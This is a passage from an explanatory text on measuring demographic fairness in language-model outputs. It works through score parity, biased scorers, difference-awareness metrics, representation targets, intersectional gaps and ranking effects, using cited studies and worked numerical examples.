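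The judge's instructions may also bias its verdicts. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judges whether a model's response favours one of two equally qualified candidates. Its instructions specify which candidate belongs to the historically privileged group and which to the marginalised one. The study acknowledges that this could prime the judge, but argues that it doesn't change which candidate the response favours. That is correct, but the judge might still misread the response. One could check this by swapping the two descriptions, rerunning the judge on the same responses, and counting how often its verdict about a candidate changes.

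Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, measured group effects in reward models, which score responses when developers train a language model on human preferences. They put "I am a woman." before one copy of an answer and "I am a man." before another, then recorded which copy scored higher. With an unbiased model, each version would score higher half the time. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on legal advice from Reddit scored the "woman" version higher about 90 per cent of the time. It scored "I am black." above "I am white." 79 per cent of the time. An answer with any of the five identity statements they tried scored higher than an answer without one in at least 90 per cent of comparisons.

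These win rates don't measure how large the preference is. A reward model that always scored one version 0.001 higher would have a win rate of 100 per cent and a parity gap of 0.001. A second test gives a better idea of the practical effect. Without prefixes, the reward model agreed with people 79 per cent of the time about which of two different answers was better. When Kumar and colleagues put "I am a man." before the answer people preferred and "I am a woman." before the other, agreement fell by 9 percentage points. When they swapped the prefixes, it rose by 6 points. The prefix usually decided between identical answers, but it changed far fewer choices between answers of different quality.

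Kumar and colleagues built reward models from seven language models and found large effects on win rates with all seven. These language models date from 2023 or earlier, so we can't tell from the results how current reward models behave. The researchers also acknowledge that people don't usually write this way. They report that augmenting the training data reduced the effect.

### Checks and corrections

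One remedy is to hide the group from the scorer. Smith and colleagues did this when measuring the style of chatbots' replies to people who had mentioned their identity. Before scoring a reply, they replaced every mention of the identity term with "left-handed", so that the style classifier wouldn't react to the term itself. In one exchange, a woman mentions that she is hard of hearing and the chatbot says it is sorry to hear that. The sympathy remains after masking, so the classifier can still detect it.

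Masking works less well when the group term is part of what makes a sentence demeaning. For example, it might change "surprisingly logical for a woman" in a physicist's profile to "surprisingly logical for a left-handed person". The masked sentence no longer insults women, so a good scorer would rate it differently. Masking also removes only the words on the evaluator's list, so a text about a Muslim may still mention a mosque or Ramadan. And masking doesn't work for scores that depend on knowing the group, such as the pronoun error score.

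Another option is to swap the group term and score the text again. If readers would judge both versions alike, any difference between the scores comes from the scorer. The evaluator can then give each text the average score of its versions, so that the choice of term no longer affects the result. It is better to run this check on the system's own texts than on templates, because a scorer's errors depend on the text. But a swap can change the meaning. "The Christian was arrested for terrorism" doesn't repeat a stereotype in the way that the same sentence about a Muslim does, so a difference in score may be correct.

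Swapping can also miss an error completely. The classifier that adds 0.08 whenever a text names a religion would add it to both the Muslim and the Christian versions. The swap test would show no difference, and averaging the versions would leave the false gap of 0.06 in place. Masking the religion with a neutral word would remove the gap if the text contained no other religious terms.

Using several scorers gives some protection. If two tools measure the same quality, the true gap is the same for both, so any difference between their observed gaps must come from error. If one tool gives a signed gap of +0.06 and another gives −0.02, at least one of them is wrong by 0.04 or more, but the comparison doesn't show which. Agreement doesn't prove that the tools are right, since two classifiers trained on similar data may share the same mistake.

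The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of the system's texts from each group. The evaluator computes the scorer's average error in each group and subtracts the difference between these averages from the observed gap. The evaluator has to average each group separately because opposite errors can cancel out when pooled. If the scorer rates texts about Muslims 0.04 too high and an equal number of other texts 0.04 too low, its overall average error is zero, but it adds 0.08 to the gap.

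Small samples limit this correction. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and people label 400 texts per group, the standard error of the estimated error difference is about 0.014. If the observed gap is 0.06 and the estimated error difference is 0.05, the corrected gap is 0.01, but a true gap of 0.03 is still plausible. Akyürek and colleagues recommend human evaluation of a subsample for every bias result, though they left the human evaluation column empty in their own example.

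Human labels can favour a group, just as the tools can. Zhang and colleagues cite a collection of tweets in which people marked messages in African American English as offensive nearly twice as often as messages with similar meanings in standard English. A classifier that matched those labels perfectly would pass the check and still be unfair.

Readers may also disagree about what score a text deserves. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) points out that groups of annotators differ systematically on subjective questions, so a judge that matches the average label may match no group's view. Suppose women rate profiles of women 0.5 for condescension on average, men rate them 0.3, and both rate everyone else's profiles 0.3. The gap between profiles of women and other profiles is 0.2 by the women's labels and zero by the men's. With equal numbers of female and male annotators, the pooled labels give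 a gap of 0.1.

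## When should the text differ between groups?

People also disagree about whether treating groups equally means writing the same text for them. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, distinguish invariance, the view that a system should behave identically for every social group, from adaptation, the view that its behaviour should vary to suit the group.

The best argument for invariance is that group membership is a poor guide to a person. A system that relies on it will often guess wrong, and some of its guesses will be stereotypes. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) examined models meant to fit their answers to a user's values. For five of seven models, adding a demographic profile raised average accuracy, by up to 0.27, but only because answers for members of the same group became more alike. The answers moved closer to those of a typical group member and reflected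 less of what distinguished each individual.

The best argument for adapting text to the group is that the correct answer sometimes depends on the group. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that the United States military draft applies only to men. They also report that Anthropic's Claude wrongly described military fitness requirements as the same for men and women. The same insult can also harm one group more than another if it repeats a stereotype about only that group.

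A possible compromise is to let the user decide. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a test of models that listen to speech, counts adapting to a speaker's age or gender as appropriate only if the speaker explicitly asks for it. This avoids unwanted guesses, but people who don't know that a law or a medical guideline treats their group differently won't know to ask.

### What people expect from suggested replies

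Lucy and colleagues studied the short replies that email and chat programs suggest. They wrote messages and varied one feature at a time: a person's name, a parental term such as "Mom", a country, two grammatical features of African American English, or an informal style with stretched words and extra punctuation. They then ran the messages through three reply systems. Some replies became warmer or less formal, and some assumed a person's gender. For most country names, they found cases where a system suggested nothing.

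The researchers then recruited 491 people in the United States through a crowdwork site. In each task, they showed participants a message with two possible replies and asked which one they would send unchanged. They also asked whether suggestions should generally adapt to the feature, and why.

More people wanted systems to adapt to style than to names. When asked whether systems should adapt to dialect, similar shares answered "never" and "always". Participants who said they spoke African American English were 21.6 per cent more likely to want adaptation at least sometimes, but only 14 people were in this group. By contrast, people who used the informal features in their own writing were 26.8 per cent less likely to want systems to always adapt to those features.

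Supporters of adapting the text cited social norms, cultural differences and useful local knowledge. One suggested wishing a traveller "a safe trip" rather than "a fun trip" if the destination was at war. Opponents worried about false assumptions, found some personalised replies "creepy", or doubted that a system could adapt well. One participant edited a reply that proposed meeting a visitor from Afghanistan at a bar, changing "a bar" to "a nearby place". The revised reply would suit almost any visitor, so careful wording can sometimes avoid the choice between adapting the text and keeping it the same.

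Participants' general views did not always match their choices. Some considered names more ambiguous about gender than words like "Dad", yet participants preferred stereotypical pronouns at similar rates for Michael and Jennifer (41.1 per cent) and for parental terms (43.9 per cent). The survey covers only people in the United States judging isolated messages. It is good evidence that no single policy will satisfy everyone, but popularity can't show that a policy is fair, since many people may be comfortable with the same stereotype.

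### Measuring difference awareness

Wang and colleagues use the term difference awareness for a model's ability to treat groups differently when it should. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating groups alike. One example they cite is BOLD, the collection of Wikipedia openings, which counts more frequent negative emotion in texts about one group as a sign of bias. Only three benchmarks required a model to recognise differences and made clear whether answers should describe the world as it is or as it should be.

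Eight new benchmarks each contain 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of the questions, the correct answer singles out one group, and in the other half it treats the groups alike. Four of the benchmarks are descriptive, meaning that their answers are matters of fact. One legal question asks what a clothing shop that bans headwear might refuse to let a job applicant wear. The correct answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice.

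The other four benchmarks are normative, meaning that the answers depend on values. One question is whether a Lakota guest or a white guest should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. Wang and colleagues count "the white guest" as the correct answer, but they expect evaluators to use only the benchmarks whose values those evaluators accept.

The table gives invented results for one benchmark. In the first row, group 1 is the one that the correct answer singles out.

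| Questions | Model picks group 1 | Model picks group 2 | Model treats them alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that call for a difference | A = 600 | B = 100 | C = 300 |
| 1,000 that call for equal treatment | D = 120 | E = 80 | F = 800 |

The first metric, DiffAware, is the share of necessary differences that the model gets right:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C) = 600/1,000 = 0.60

The second, CtxtAware (for contextual awareness), compares those correct answers with the cases where the model differentiated but should not have:

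CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E) = 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75

An evaluator needs both DiffAware and CtxtAware. A model that always singles out a group, and picks the correct one whenever there is one, has a perfect DiffAware of 1 but a CtxtAware of only 0.5. A model that rarely differentiates, doing so correctly 100 times and wrongly 10 times, has a CtxtAware of 0.91 but a DiffAware of 0.10.

Neither metric distinguishes B from C. If the model moved all 300 answers from C to B, both results would stay the same. But telling the Lakota guest to avoid the war bonnet seems a worse mistake than telling both guests that they may wear it.

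Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on older fairness benchmarks but rarely reached 0.75 on the new metrics. Telling models to avoid bias lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, even on factual questions. A model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then change its answer to "neither" after such an instruction. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

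The scores also depend on the format of the questions. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) changed only the format of the answer options and whether the model gave its reasons before or after its answer. GPT-5.5's DiffAware score ranged from 0.26 to 0.55 on questions about which of two phrases is more harmful, but only from 0.85 to 0.90 on questions about who works in which occupation. A difference of 0.1 between two models on the first set could come entirely from the format.

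### Is equal treatment a shortcut?

A model that can recognise group differences might still get a low DiffAware score. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that identifying a relevant difference and inferring what follows from it are hard to do at once, so the model defaults to the easier rule of treating everyone alike.

To test this, the researchers split the task into two steps. The model first labels the question "liberty" if group membership should not matter or "difference" if it should, and then answers it. The labels come from John Rawls's theory of justice. The researchers compared this method with four one-step methods, including asking directly and showing the model two solved examples, on ten models and the four normative benchmarks. The two-step method had the highest DiffAware in 28 of the 40 model-benchmark combinations.

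Part of that improvement came from singling out groups more often, whether or not it was right to do so. The table shows two models' results on questions about whether an occupation should make extra efforts to recruit or support a particular group.

| Model | Method | DiffAware | CtxtAware | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Direct question | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Two steps | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
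| GLM-5.1 | Direct question | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| GLM-5.1 | Two steps | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

GLM-5.1 became much better overall. GPT-5.6 Luna became worse because it singled out a group on about 860 of 1,000 equal-treatment questions, up from about 560. In the first step, eight of the ten models labelled more than 96 per cent of the questions "difference", although the correct figure was 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may move the shortcut to the first step without removing it.

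The proposed explanation, a habit of treating groups alike, fits some models better than others. When asked directly, GLM-5.1 gave the equal-treatment answer to almost all of the recruitment questions that called for it, and to most of those that didn't. But on questions about harmful stereotypes, the published scores imply that four of the ten models never chose the equal-treatment answer in the 1,000 cases where it was correct, which such a habit can't explain.

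Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, found a similar tendency in Llama 3 8B, one of those four models. They asked it only whether answering a question correctly required recognising a group difference. It said yes for 88.6 per cent of the questions, when the right figure was 50.2 per cent. (They also report that 26.8 per cent of its outputs were refusals or had no readable answer, so the first figure presumably leaves those out.)

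Recognising a difference also doesn't always lead to a better answer. Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' first-step labels with the correct label or its opposite. On the recruitment questions, GPT-5.6 Luna had a DiffAware of 0.92 with correct labels and 0.42 with wrong ones. But on the stereotype questions, Qwen3 8B did better with wrong labels (0.69) than with correct ones (0.59).

In seven of the models, switching off the neurons most strongly associated with equal treatment made the models worse at recognising when groups should be treated alike, and switching off those for difference made them worse at recognising when they shouldn't. This suggests that the models represent the two principles separately. It is weaker evidence about why a model prefers one of them when it isn't told which applies.

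### Scores that allow justified differences

Score parity allows texts to differ a good deal between groups, because it requires only equal average scores. Suppose a medical guideline recommends regular breast scans for women of 60 but not for men, and a health chatbot answers questions from both. An evaluator scores each answer 1 if the advice fits the person who asked and 0 if it doesn't.

If the chatbot recommends the scan to every woman and no man, both groups average 1 and the parity gap is zero, even though the texts differ. If it recommends the scan to everyone, the women still average 1 but the men average 0, so the gap is 1 even though everyone received the same advice.

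The survey of suggested replies gives a real example of identical treatment producing unequal results. Participants found informal replies unusable in 9.5 per cent of cases when the incoming message was casual, and in 28.6 per cent when it was less casual. If we treated message style as the attribute, a system that gave informal replies to both kinds of message would have a usability gap of about 0.19, and it would have to adapt its replies to the style of the message to close that gap.

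A score for fit needs a defensible standard of what fits. For the scan, the evaluator can cite the guideline. Suppose a careers chatbot offers extra help to every Black student and to no white student. One evaluator thinks past exclusion justifies this, and gives 1 to an answer that offers the help to a Black student or withholds it from a white student, so the gap between the groups' scores is 0. Another thinks every student should get the offer, and gives 1 only to answers that include it, so the gap is 1. Both evaluators apply the definition correctly, but they disagree about what is just.

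Even with an agreed standard, equal averages don't show that each difference was justified. Suppose that in each group, 90 per cent of the health chatbot's answers fit the person. The remaining answers to women omit the scan, while those to men omit advice about depression because of a stereotype that men won't want to discuss it. The groups' scores are equal, but a tenth of the men have received worse advice because of that stereotype.

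A model can also give a bad reason for a correct answer. Pan and colleagues describe a model that correctly says a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholic candidates for a director of religious education, then explains that "Catholics possess superior moral understanding". This answer would get full marks if only its conclusion were scored. Pan and colleagues also found that training models to make more accurate decisions about group differences could make their explanations more harmful.

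It would help to separate the prompts before scoring them, according to whether the group affects what a correct response requires, much as Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) labelled pairs of prompts in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. Where the group doesn't affect this, the evaluator can use matched prompts and an attribute-blind score. Where it does, the evaluator can score each response's fit and ask reviewers to read the passages that differ. People still have to label the prompts, but others can then see and challenge those labels.

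### When the prompt names no group

Some prompts leave the choice of group to the model. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six models to create "a CEO in the United States" 30 times each. Between 77 and 100 per cent of the characters were women, depending on the model. Even the lowest figure is unlikely to be due to chance, because a model equally likely to write about a man or a woman would produce 23 or more women in 30 attempts only about three times in a thousand.

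As with the profession prompts in BOLD, gender appears only in the output, so score parity can't tell us whether these shares are fair.

Treating A as a random draw, as Sicilia and Alikhani do for a blurry photograph, doesn't rescue the definition. Suppose the CEO is a woman with probability 0.33. The model's text doesn't depend on this draw, so any attribute-blind score has the same average for A = 1 and A = 0, and the gap is zero however many of the CEOs are women.

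The error score for mentioning gender gives a stranger result. Let q be the share of texts about a woman, and suppose every text makes the character's gender clear. The average error is 1 − q when A = 1 and q when A = 0, so the gap is

|(1 − q) − q| = |1 − 2q|

This is zero only if exactly half of the CEOs are women. The formula no longer includes the probability of 0.33, and it sets a target of 50 per cent that nobody has argued for.

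Zheng and colleagues consider three figures that an evaluator might compare the results with.

| Comparison | Share of women |
|---|---|
| Current chief executives in the United States | 33.0% |
| Residents of the United States | 49.8% |
| Equal shares for each gender category | 50.0% |

They argue that none of these becomes a standard of fairness just because the data exist. An evaluator has to say what the outputs are for, whose representation matters and why, how to divide the shares among those people, and which data measure the result. The evaluator then needs a further argument to call a departure from the target unfair.

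For ordinary requests to invent a character, they use the resident population rather than the figure for current chief executives. They assume that a request naming a country concerns the people who live there, and they give each resident equal weight. They reject the chief executive figure because it reflects education, barriers to promotion and discrimination as well as anything that might justify the difference, and because an invented CEO doesn't have to resemble the present workforce. They would accept that figure for a task meant to simulate that workforce.

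If each category gets equal weight, the target depends on how the evaluator draws the categories. Suppose a country is 60 per cent Christian and 40 per cent Muslim. Equal shares for the two religions would make half of the characters Christian. If the evaluator lists Catholics and Protestants separately, the Christian share rises to two thirds. Giving each person equal weight keeps it at 60 per cent in both cases.

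For gender, population shares and equal shares give almost the same target, but for other attributes they can differ greatly. Zheng and colleagues collected 51,840 texts about people in six occupations and 12 countries or regions. They compared the characters' race, religion and sexual orientation with population figures, using a divergence that runs from 0 to 1. Comparing the same texts with equal shares for each category instead changed the individual results by an average of 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model.

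An evaluator could object to using residents as the reference population, because the relevant public might instead be citizens, the system's users or a story's intended readers. Residents also include children, who can't plausibly be chief executives, so an evaluator might prefer to count only adults or people qualified for the job. Zheng and colleagues accept other targets if someone justifies them. This makes their proposal easier to defend, but two evaluators who both state their assumptions can still reach opposite verdicts.

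Women are overrepresented among the generated CEOs in all three figures in the table. Someone who wants fiction to offset decades of stories about male executives could still defend a share well above half. According to Zheng and colleagues, that person would have to say which groups should benefit, by how much and on what grounds. Others might reject a numerical target and ask only that no group disappear from the results.

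The shares also vary with the language of the prompt. In a separate test with one model, 68.4 per cent of characters were women when the prompts were in English and 43.2 per cent when they were in Chinese. A model's result may therefore hold only for the set of prompts tested.

A system could generate an ideal share of characters from each group and still portray them unfairly. For example, half of the CEOs could be women, but every story about them could dwell on childcare. An evaluator can test for this by asking for a female CEO in some prompts and a male CEO in others. The group is then part of the context, so score parity applies again.

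## What can be wrong when the gap is zero?

Stories about female and male CEOs can have equal average scores and still all be terrible, even when the score is sensible and the scorer has been checked against human labels. For example, the writer who tosses a coin to decide whether to use female words has a gap of zero under two different scores, but the stories are too bad to publish.

### Equally bad text

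In the ten invented profiles, women average 0.4 for agency and everyone else averages 0.6. The system can close this gap by describing more of the women as leaders, or by describing fewer of the others as leaders until they also average 0.4. Both changes satisfy score parity equally well. Lowering the higher score is sometimes right, for instance if the men's profiles credit them with work that their teams did. It is much harder to defend when the score measures accuracy, since nobody benefits from more mistakes.

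Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, dealt with this problem in models that write reports on chest X-rays. Such reports seldom contain words like "he" or "she", so the researchers scored how well each generated report agreed with a reference report, then compared the averages by age, gender and race. Their gap is the highest group average minus the lowest. They point out that a model which is uniformly weak will have a small gap, and they therefore combine the gap with overall quality:

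Equity-scaled score = overall average / (1 + gap)

A system with an overall average of 0.80 and a gap of 0.10 gets 0.80/1.10, or about 0.73. A system with an average of 0.50 and no gap gets 0.50, so the first system scores higher despite its gap.

The formula sets how much average quality can be lost in exchange for equality. The first system would get the same result with no gap and an average of 0.73, so removing its gap of 0.10 makes up for a loss of about 0.07 in average quality. For a system with an average of 0.40, removing the same gap makes up for a loss of only 0.04. Nothing in the formula explains why these amounts are right.

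The penalties for gaps can also be large enough to favor a system that is worse for everyone. Suppose the system with an average of 0.80 serves two groups of equal size, which average 0.85 and 0.75. A rival system averages 0.74 for both groups. The rival is worse for each group, but its equity-scaled score is 0.74, compared with 0.73 for the first system. With two groups of equal size and unequal averages, there is always a system that is worse for both groups but scores higher if the lower group's average is above 0.5.

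The penalty for a gap also depends on the units. Bhosale and colleagues measure quality from 0 to 100, so a gap of one point halves the score. The table uses their GREEN results, with race as the attribute. GREEN uses a language model to look for clinically significant errors. LLaVA-Rad is an existing radiology model, and FairLLaVA is Bhosale and colleagues' own. The last column repeats the calculation with quality measured from 0 to 1.

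| Model | Overall quality | Race gap | Equity-scaled score (0 to 100) | Equity-scaled score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.1 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 0.16 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 35.8 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0.33 |
| FairLLaVA | 34.3 | 10.0 | 3.1 | 0.31 |

On the scale from 0 to 100, the weakest model comes first, which the metric was supposed to prevent. Bhosale and colleagues acknowledge that some general-purpose models look better on GREEN largely because they perform badly for everyone. FairLLaVA had the best equity-scaled score in seven of twelve comparisons, but some of that success also depends on the units. On BLEU-1, which counts words shared with the reference report, it beats LLaVA-Rad for race by 13.4 to 5.3 when quality is measured from 0 to 100, but loses by 0.34 to 0.36 when quality is measured from 0 to 1.

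It seems better to publish every group's average next to the gap, so that anyone comparing two versions of a system can see whether any group's average fell. If a single number is unavoidable, using the worst-off group's average at least ranks a version where it is 0.75 above one where it is 0.74, though it doesn't reflect improvements in text about other groups.

### Groups within groups

Averages for women and for Black people can both look fine while Black women fare badly. Suppose a website has equal numbers of profiles in four categories, with these average agency scores:

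| | Black | White | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Men | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

There is no gender gap and no race gap, but white women score twice as high as Black women. Both gaps are zero whenever the two scores on each diagonal of the table are equal. Even a system that scored 0 for Black women and white men, and 1 for everyone else, would pass both tests.

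Sicilia and Alikhani's procedure for race or religion checks one category at a time, so it would miss this pattern. An evaluator can still detect it with their definition by setting A = 1 for Black women and A = 0 for everyone else. The averages are then 0.2 and 0.33, a gap of 0.13.

Some evidence of this problem comes from hiring, where language models score applicants instead of writing about them. US auditors often divide a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group and treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), the best language model, DeepSeek R1, narrowly passed when applicants were grouped by race, with a lowest ratio of 0.809, but had larger disparities across combinations of race and gender. Part of that difference could be chance, because combining race with gender creates more groups, and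 the lowest of many noisy ratios tends to be lower than the lowest of a few.

The number of combinations grows quickly. The two genders, five racial categories and three age bands that Bhosale and colleagues used make 30. In one of their analyses, only 51 of 2,000 test cases came from Hispanic or Latino patients. Dividing those 51 cases by gender and age leaves about eight or nine per combination. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of each average is then about 0.07, which is too large for most of the gaps discussed so far to be detected. An evaluator testing the profile writer can write more prompts about Hispanic women over 65, but a hospital can't produce more X-rays of them on request.

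Bhosale and colleagues also compared racial groups among patients of the same gender and age band. The gap in GREEN scores between racial groups was 6.3 points for LLaVA-Rad and 4.8 for FairLLaVA, so FairLLaVA looks fairer. In the ordinary comparison, which mixes all ages and genders, the gap was 8.0 for LLaVA-Rad and 10.0 for FairLLaVA, so FairLLaVA looks less fair. The results may differ because the racial groups differ in age and quality varied a great deal with age, or because of sampling error in the small groups.

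Pooling different tasks can hide a gap in much the same way. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines data from pymetrics, a company whose algorithm screened applicants for many employers. Across all positions, the algorithm selected 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the usual test. But the study argues that auditors should analyse each position separately, since an applicant rejected for one job gains nothing when another employer selects more people from the same group.

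*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a recent audit of language models that score applicants, found no overall score differences associated with names, but it gives examples of possible differences for particular combinations of model and job. Such examples may be false alarms, since an audit that tests 56 combinations at the 5 per cent level can be expected to produce about three by chance. The evaluator could check by repeating the test on new résumés for only those combinations.

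### Copying one group better than another

A system could write about the same invented chemist every time someone asks for a biography of a woman, and about a new scientist every time someone asks for a biography of a man. If every biography deserves full marks for quality, the parity gap is zero. The repetition is still a fault, but readers can see it only by comparing several of the biographies.

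Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, propose a definition of fairness that can detect this. They start from a target distribution P, such as all the biographies on Wikipedia, and compare it with the distribution Q of what the model writes. They measure the difference with an f-divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ q(x) × f(p(x)/q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of text x under P and Q, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. A further term covers texts that the model never writes. Different choices of f give different divergences; f(t) = |t − 1|/2, for example, gives the total variation distance. All the usual choices give zero when the model reproduces the target exactly.

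Write Pₐ for the target biographies of group a, and Qₐ for the model's biographies of that group. Equalized generative treatment requires, for every two groups a and b,

|D(Pₐ‖Qₐ) − D(P_b‖Q_b)| ≤ δ

where δ is the tolerance. In words, the model must reproduce each group's texts about equally well.

Vérine and colleagues criticize fairness criteria based on proportions, which require a model to generate each group either equally often or as often as it appears in the target. Score parity is different because it averages scores within each group and ignores the groups' sizes.

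Getting the proportions right provably guarantees nothing about how well a model reproduces each group. When the groups have equal shares in the target, a model can have the correct shares and any attainable overall divergence above zero, yet reproduce one group worse than all the others. For any difference smaller than that overall divergence, there is such a model whose divergence for one group exceeds that for every other group by at least that difference.

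The main step in the proof is that, when the shares match, the overall divergence is the average of the groups' divergences, weighted by their shares. An average of 1 can come from two divergences of 1 or from two very unequal ones. The paper illustrates this with numbers on a line instead of texts. The target has two humps, one on each side of zero, and each is a group containing half of the probability. The model is a single bell curve, rescaled so that half of its probability also lies on each side. Two such curves have an overall divergence of 1, but one fits both humps about equally well, while the other has divergences of 0.02 and 1.98 for the two groups.

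Vérine and colleagues conclude that fidelity to one group can be "arbitrarily poor", but the weighted average limits how poor it can be. No group's divergence can exceed the overall divergence divided by the group's share of the target. If the overall divergence is 0.1, a group that makes up half of the target has a divergence of at most 0.2. For a group that makes up 2 per cent, the limit is 5, which is above the maximum on many scales. A good overall result therefore gives assurance about large groups but very little about small ones.

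A divergence compares two whole distributions rather than averaging scores for single texts, so no choice of scoring function turns score parity into equalized generative treatment. A model can also satisfy equalized generative treatment and fail score parity. In the Wikipedia sentences collected for BOLD, positive regard was 6.7 percentage points more common for men than for women. A model that copied the distribution of those sentences perfectly would have a divergence of zero for both groups and a parity gap of 0.067.

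To test real models, Vérine and colleagues asked four small language models to each choose a person and write the summary of a Wikipedia article about them. They converted the generated and real biographies to lists of numbers that represent their content, then measured precision and recall for each gender. Precision is the share of generated biographies that fall in the region occupied by real ones. Recall is the share of real biographies that fall in the region occupied by generated ones. The table gives the results for the Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, in per cent.

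| Measure | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 53.1 | 78.4 | 25.4 |
| Recall | 87.4 | 72.3 | 15.1 |

The model's biographies of women resembled real ones more often, but they covered less of the variety among real women. All four models showed this pattern. When the prompt specified the gender, which lets a developer set each gender's share directly, the differences for this model were still 24.3 and 12.3 points.

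Women did better on one measure and worse on the other, so these results don't show that the models simply treated women worse. The size of the combined difference also depends on how it is calculated. Vérine and colleagues report 40.4 points for this model, adding the sizes of the two differences. In a parallel experiment with images of faces, they added each group's precision and recall and then compared the totals. Doing the same for the biographies gives only 10.3 points, because the two differences partly cancel.

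Like score parity, equalized generative treatment can be achieved by making one group's texts worse. Suppose the lowest divergence a model can achieve is 0.1 for men and 0.3 for women. Exact equality then requires a divergence of at least 0.3 for both, so the men's texts have to get worse. Vérine and colleagues prove a general version of this and acknowledge that reducing disparities usually makes results worse for the best-served group.

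In one experiment with faces, a training method that concentrates on whichever group has the larger loss reduced the difference in recall between men and women from 4.2 points to 0.2. But recall fell for both groups, from 91.7 to 86.6 per cent for men and from 87.5 to 86.4 per cent for women. Recall for all faces together still rose from 84.3 to 91.2 per cent, which is possible because the researchers estimated it from the pooled images instead of averaging the groups' results. An equity-scaled score based on the pooled figure would therefore have clearly improved, even though recall fell for both men and women.

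### Equal averages, unequal choices

If a committee gives prizes to the scientists with the highest-scoring profiles, equal averages don't ensure equal chances. Suppose eight scientists have these scores:

| Group | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Women | 0.82, 0.81, 0.79, 0.78 | 0.80 |

The parity gap is zero, but if there are three prizes, men win all of them. The man with a score of 0.44 lowers his group's average without affecting the other men's chances. When k people are chosen, the result depends only on who scores above the cut-off. With few places, the cut-off is high, so only the highest scores in each group matter.

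Cyberey and colleagues ran into this problem when they simulated selections with ten language models, all from 2024 or earlier. For résumé screening, they asked each model whether a candidate was a good fit for a job and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. In each of 1,800 rounds, they drew eight candidates, one from every combination of two genders and four racial groups, and selected those with the highest scores. For essay grading, the models rated essays by college students from ten Asian countries and by native English speakers on a scale of 1 to 5.

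The selection gap is the share of a group's candidates who were chosen minus the share chosen from a reference group. The reference groups were white men and first-language speakers. Cyberey and colleagues checked how well various bias measures predicted this gap.

They recommend the rank-biserial correlation, which compares every possible pair with one candidate from each group. It equals f − u, where f is the share of pairs in which the first group's candidate scores higher and u is the share in which that candidate scores lower. It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when each group scores higher equally often. In the table of scientists, the men score higher in 12 of the 16 pairs and the women in 4, so the result is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

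The next table shows how strongly three measures correlated with the selection gap. The Wasserstein-1 distance has no direction, so its correlation is with the absolute size of the gap.

| Measure | Résumé screening | Essay grading |
|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | −0.09 | 0.86 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For résumés, the average score gap remained a poor predictor when Cyberey and colleagues varied the number of places from one to five, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.19. It also tended to rank more biased models as fairer. A long tail of low values, like the 0.44 in the example, skewed the résumé scores.

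The poor result for the Wasserstein-1 distance is more surprising, because groups with identical score distributions have the same chance of a place. But the distance measures how far apart the scores are, and a ranking depends only on their order. If every score in one group is slightly higher than every score in the other, the distance is small, but the higher-scoring group still takes every place.

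The rank-biserial correlation isn't a perfect substitute either. Suppose one group has scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other has 0.6 and 0.5. Each group wins two of the four pairs, so the correlation is zero, but if there is only one place, the first group always gets it. The measure may also have benefited from the design of the résumé experiment, where each round contained one candidate from every group, so a candidate's rank depended on how many pairwise comparisons they won.

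*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) looks directly at the top of the ranking. For each job, the researchers made 41 versions of a résumé with the same relevant content. One was neutral, and the other 40 contained subtle signs of the applicant's background. A language model scored each version from 1 to 100. The Top-Score Rate is the share of jobs for which a résumé from a given group got the highest score of any version. It should be 100 per cent for every group, since all 41 versions should tie. If one group's résumés always got 91 and the rest got 92, the parity gap on a scale from 0 to 1 would be 0.01, but the group's Top-Score Rate would be zero.

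Both studies scored candidates, not generated text. They show how an average can mislead when somebody ranks people by score, but not how often this would happen with generated profiles or letters of recommendation. An evaluator who expects a committee to rank scientists by their profiles could run the same kind of simulation with the real number of prizes. If nobody ranks a chatbot's replies, there is no cut-off, and the average may be a reasonable summary.

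## Can a model be trained to satisfy score parity?

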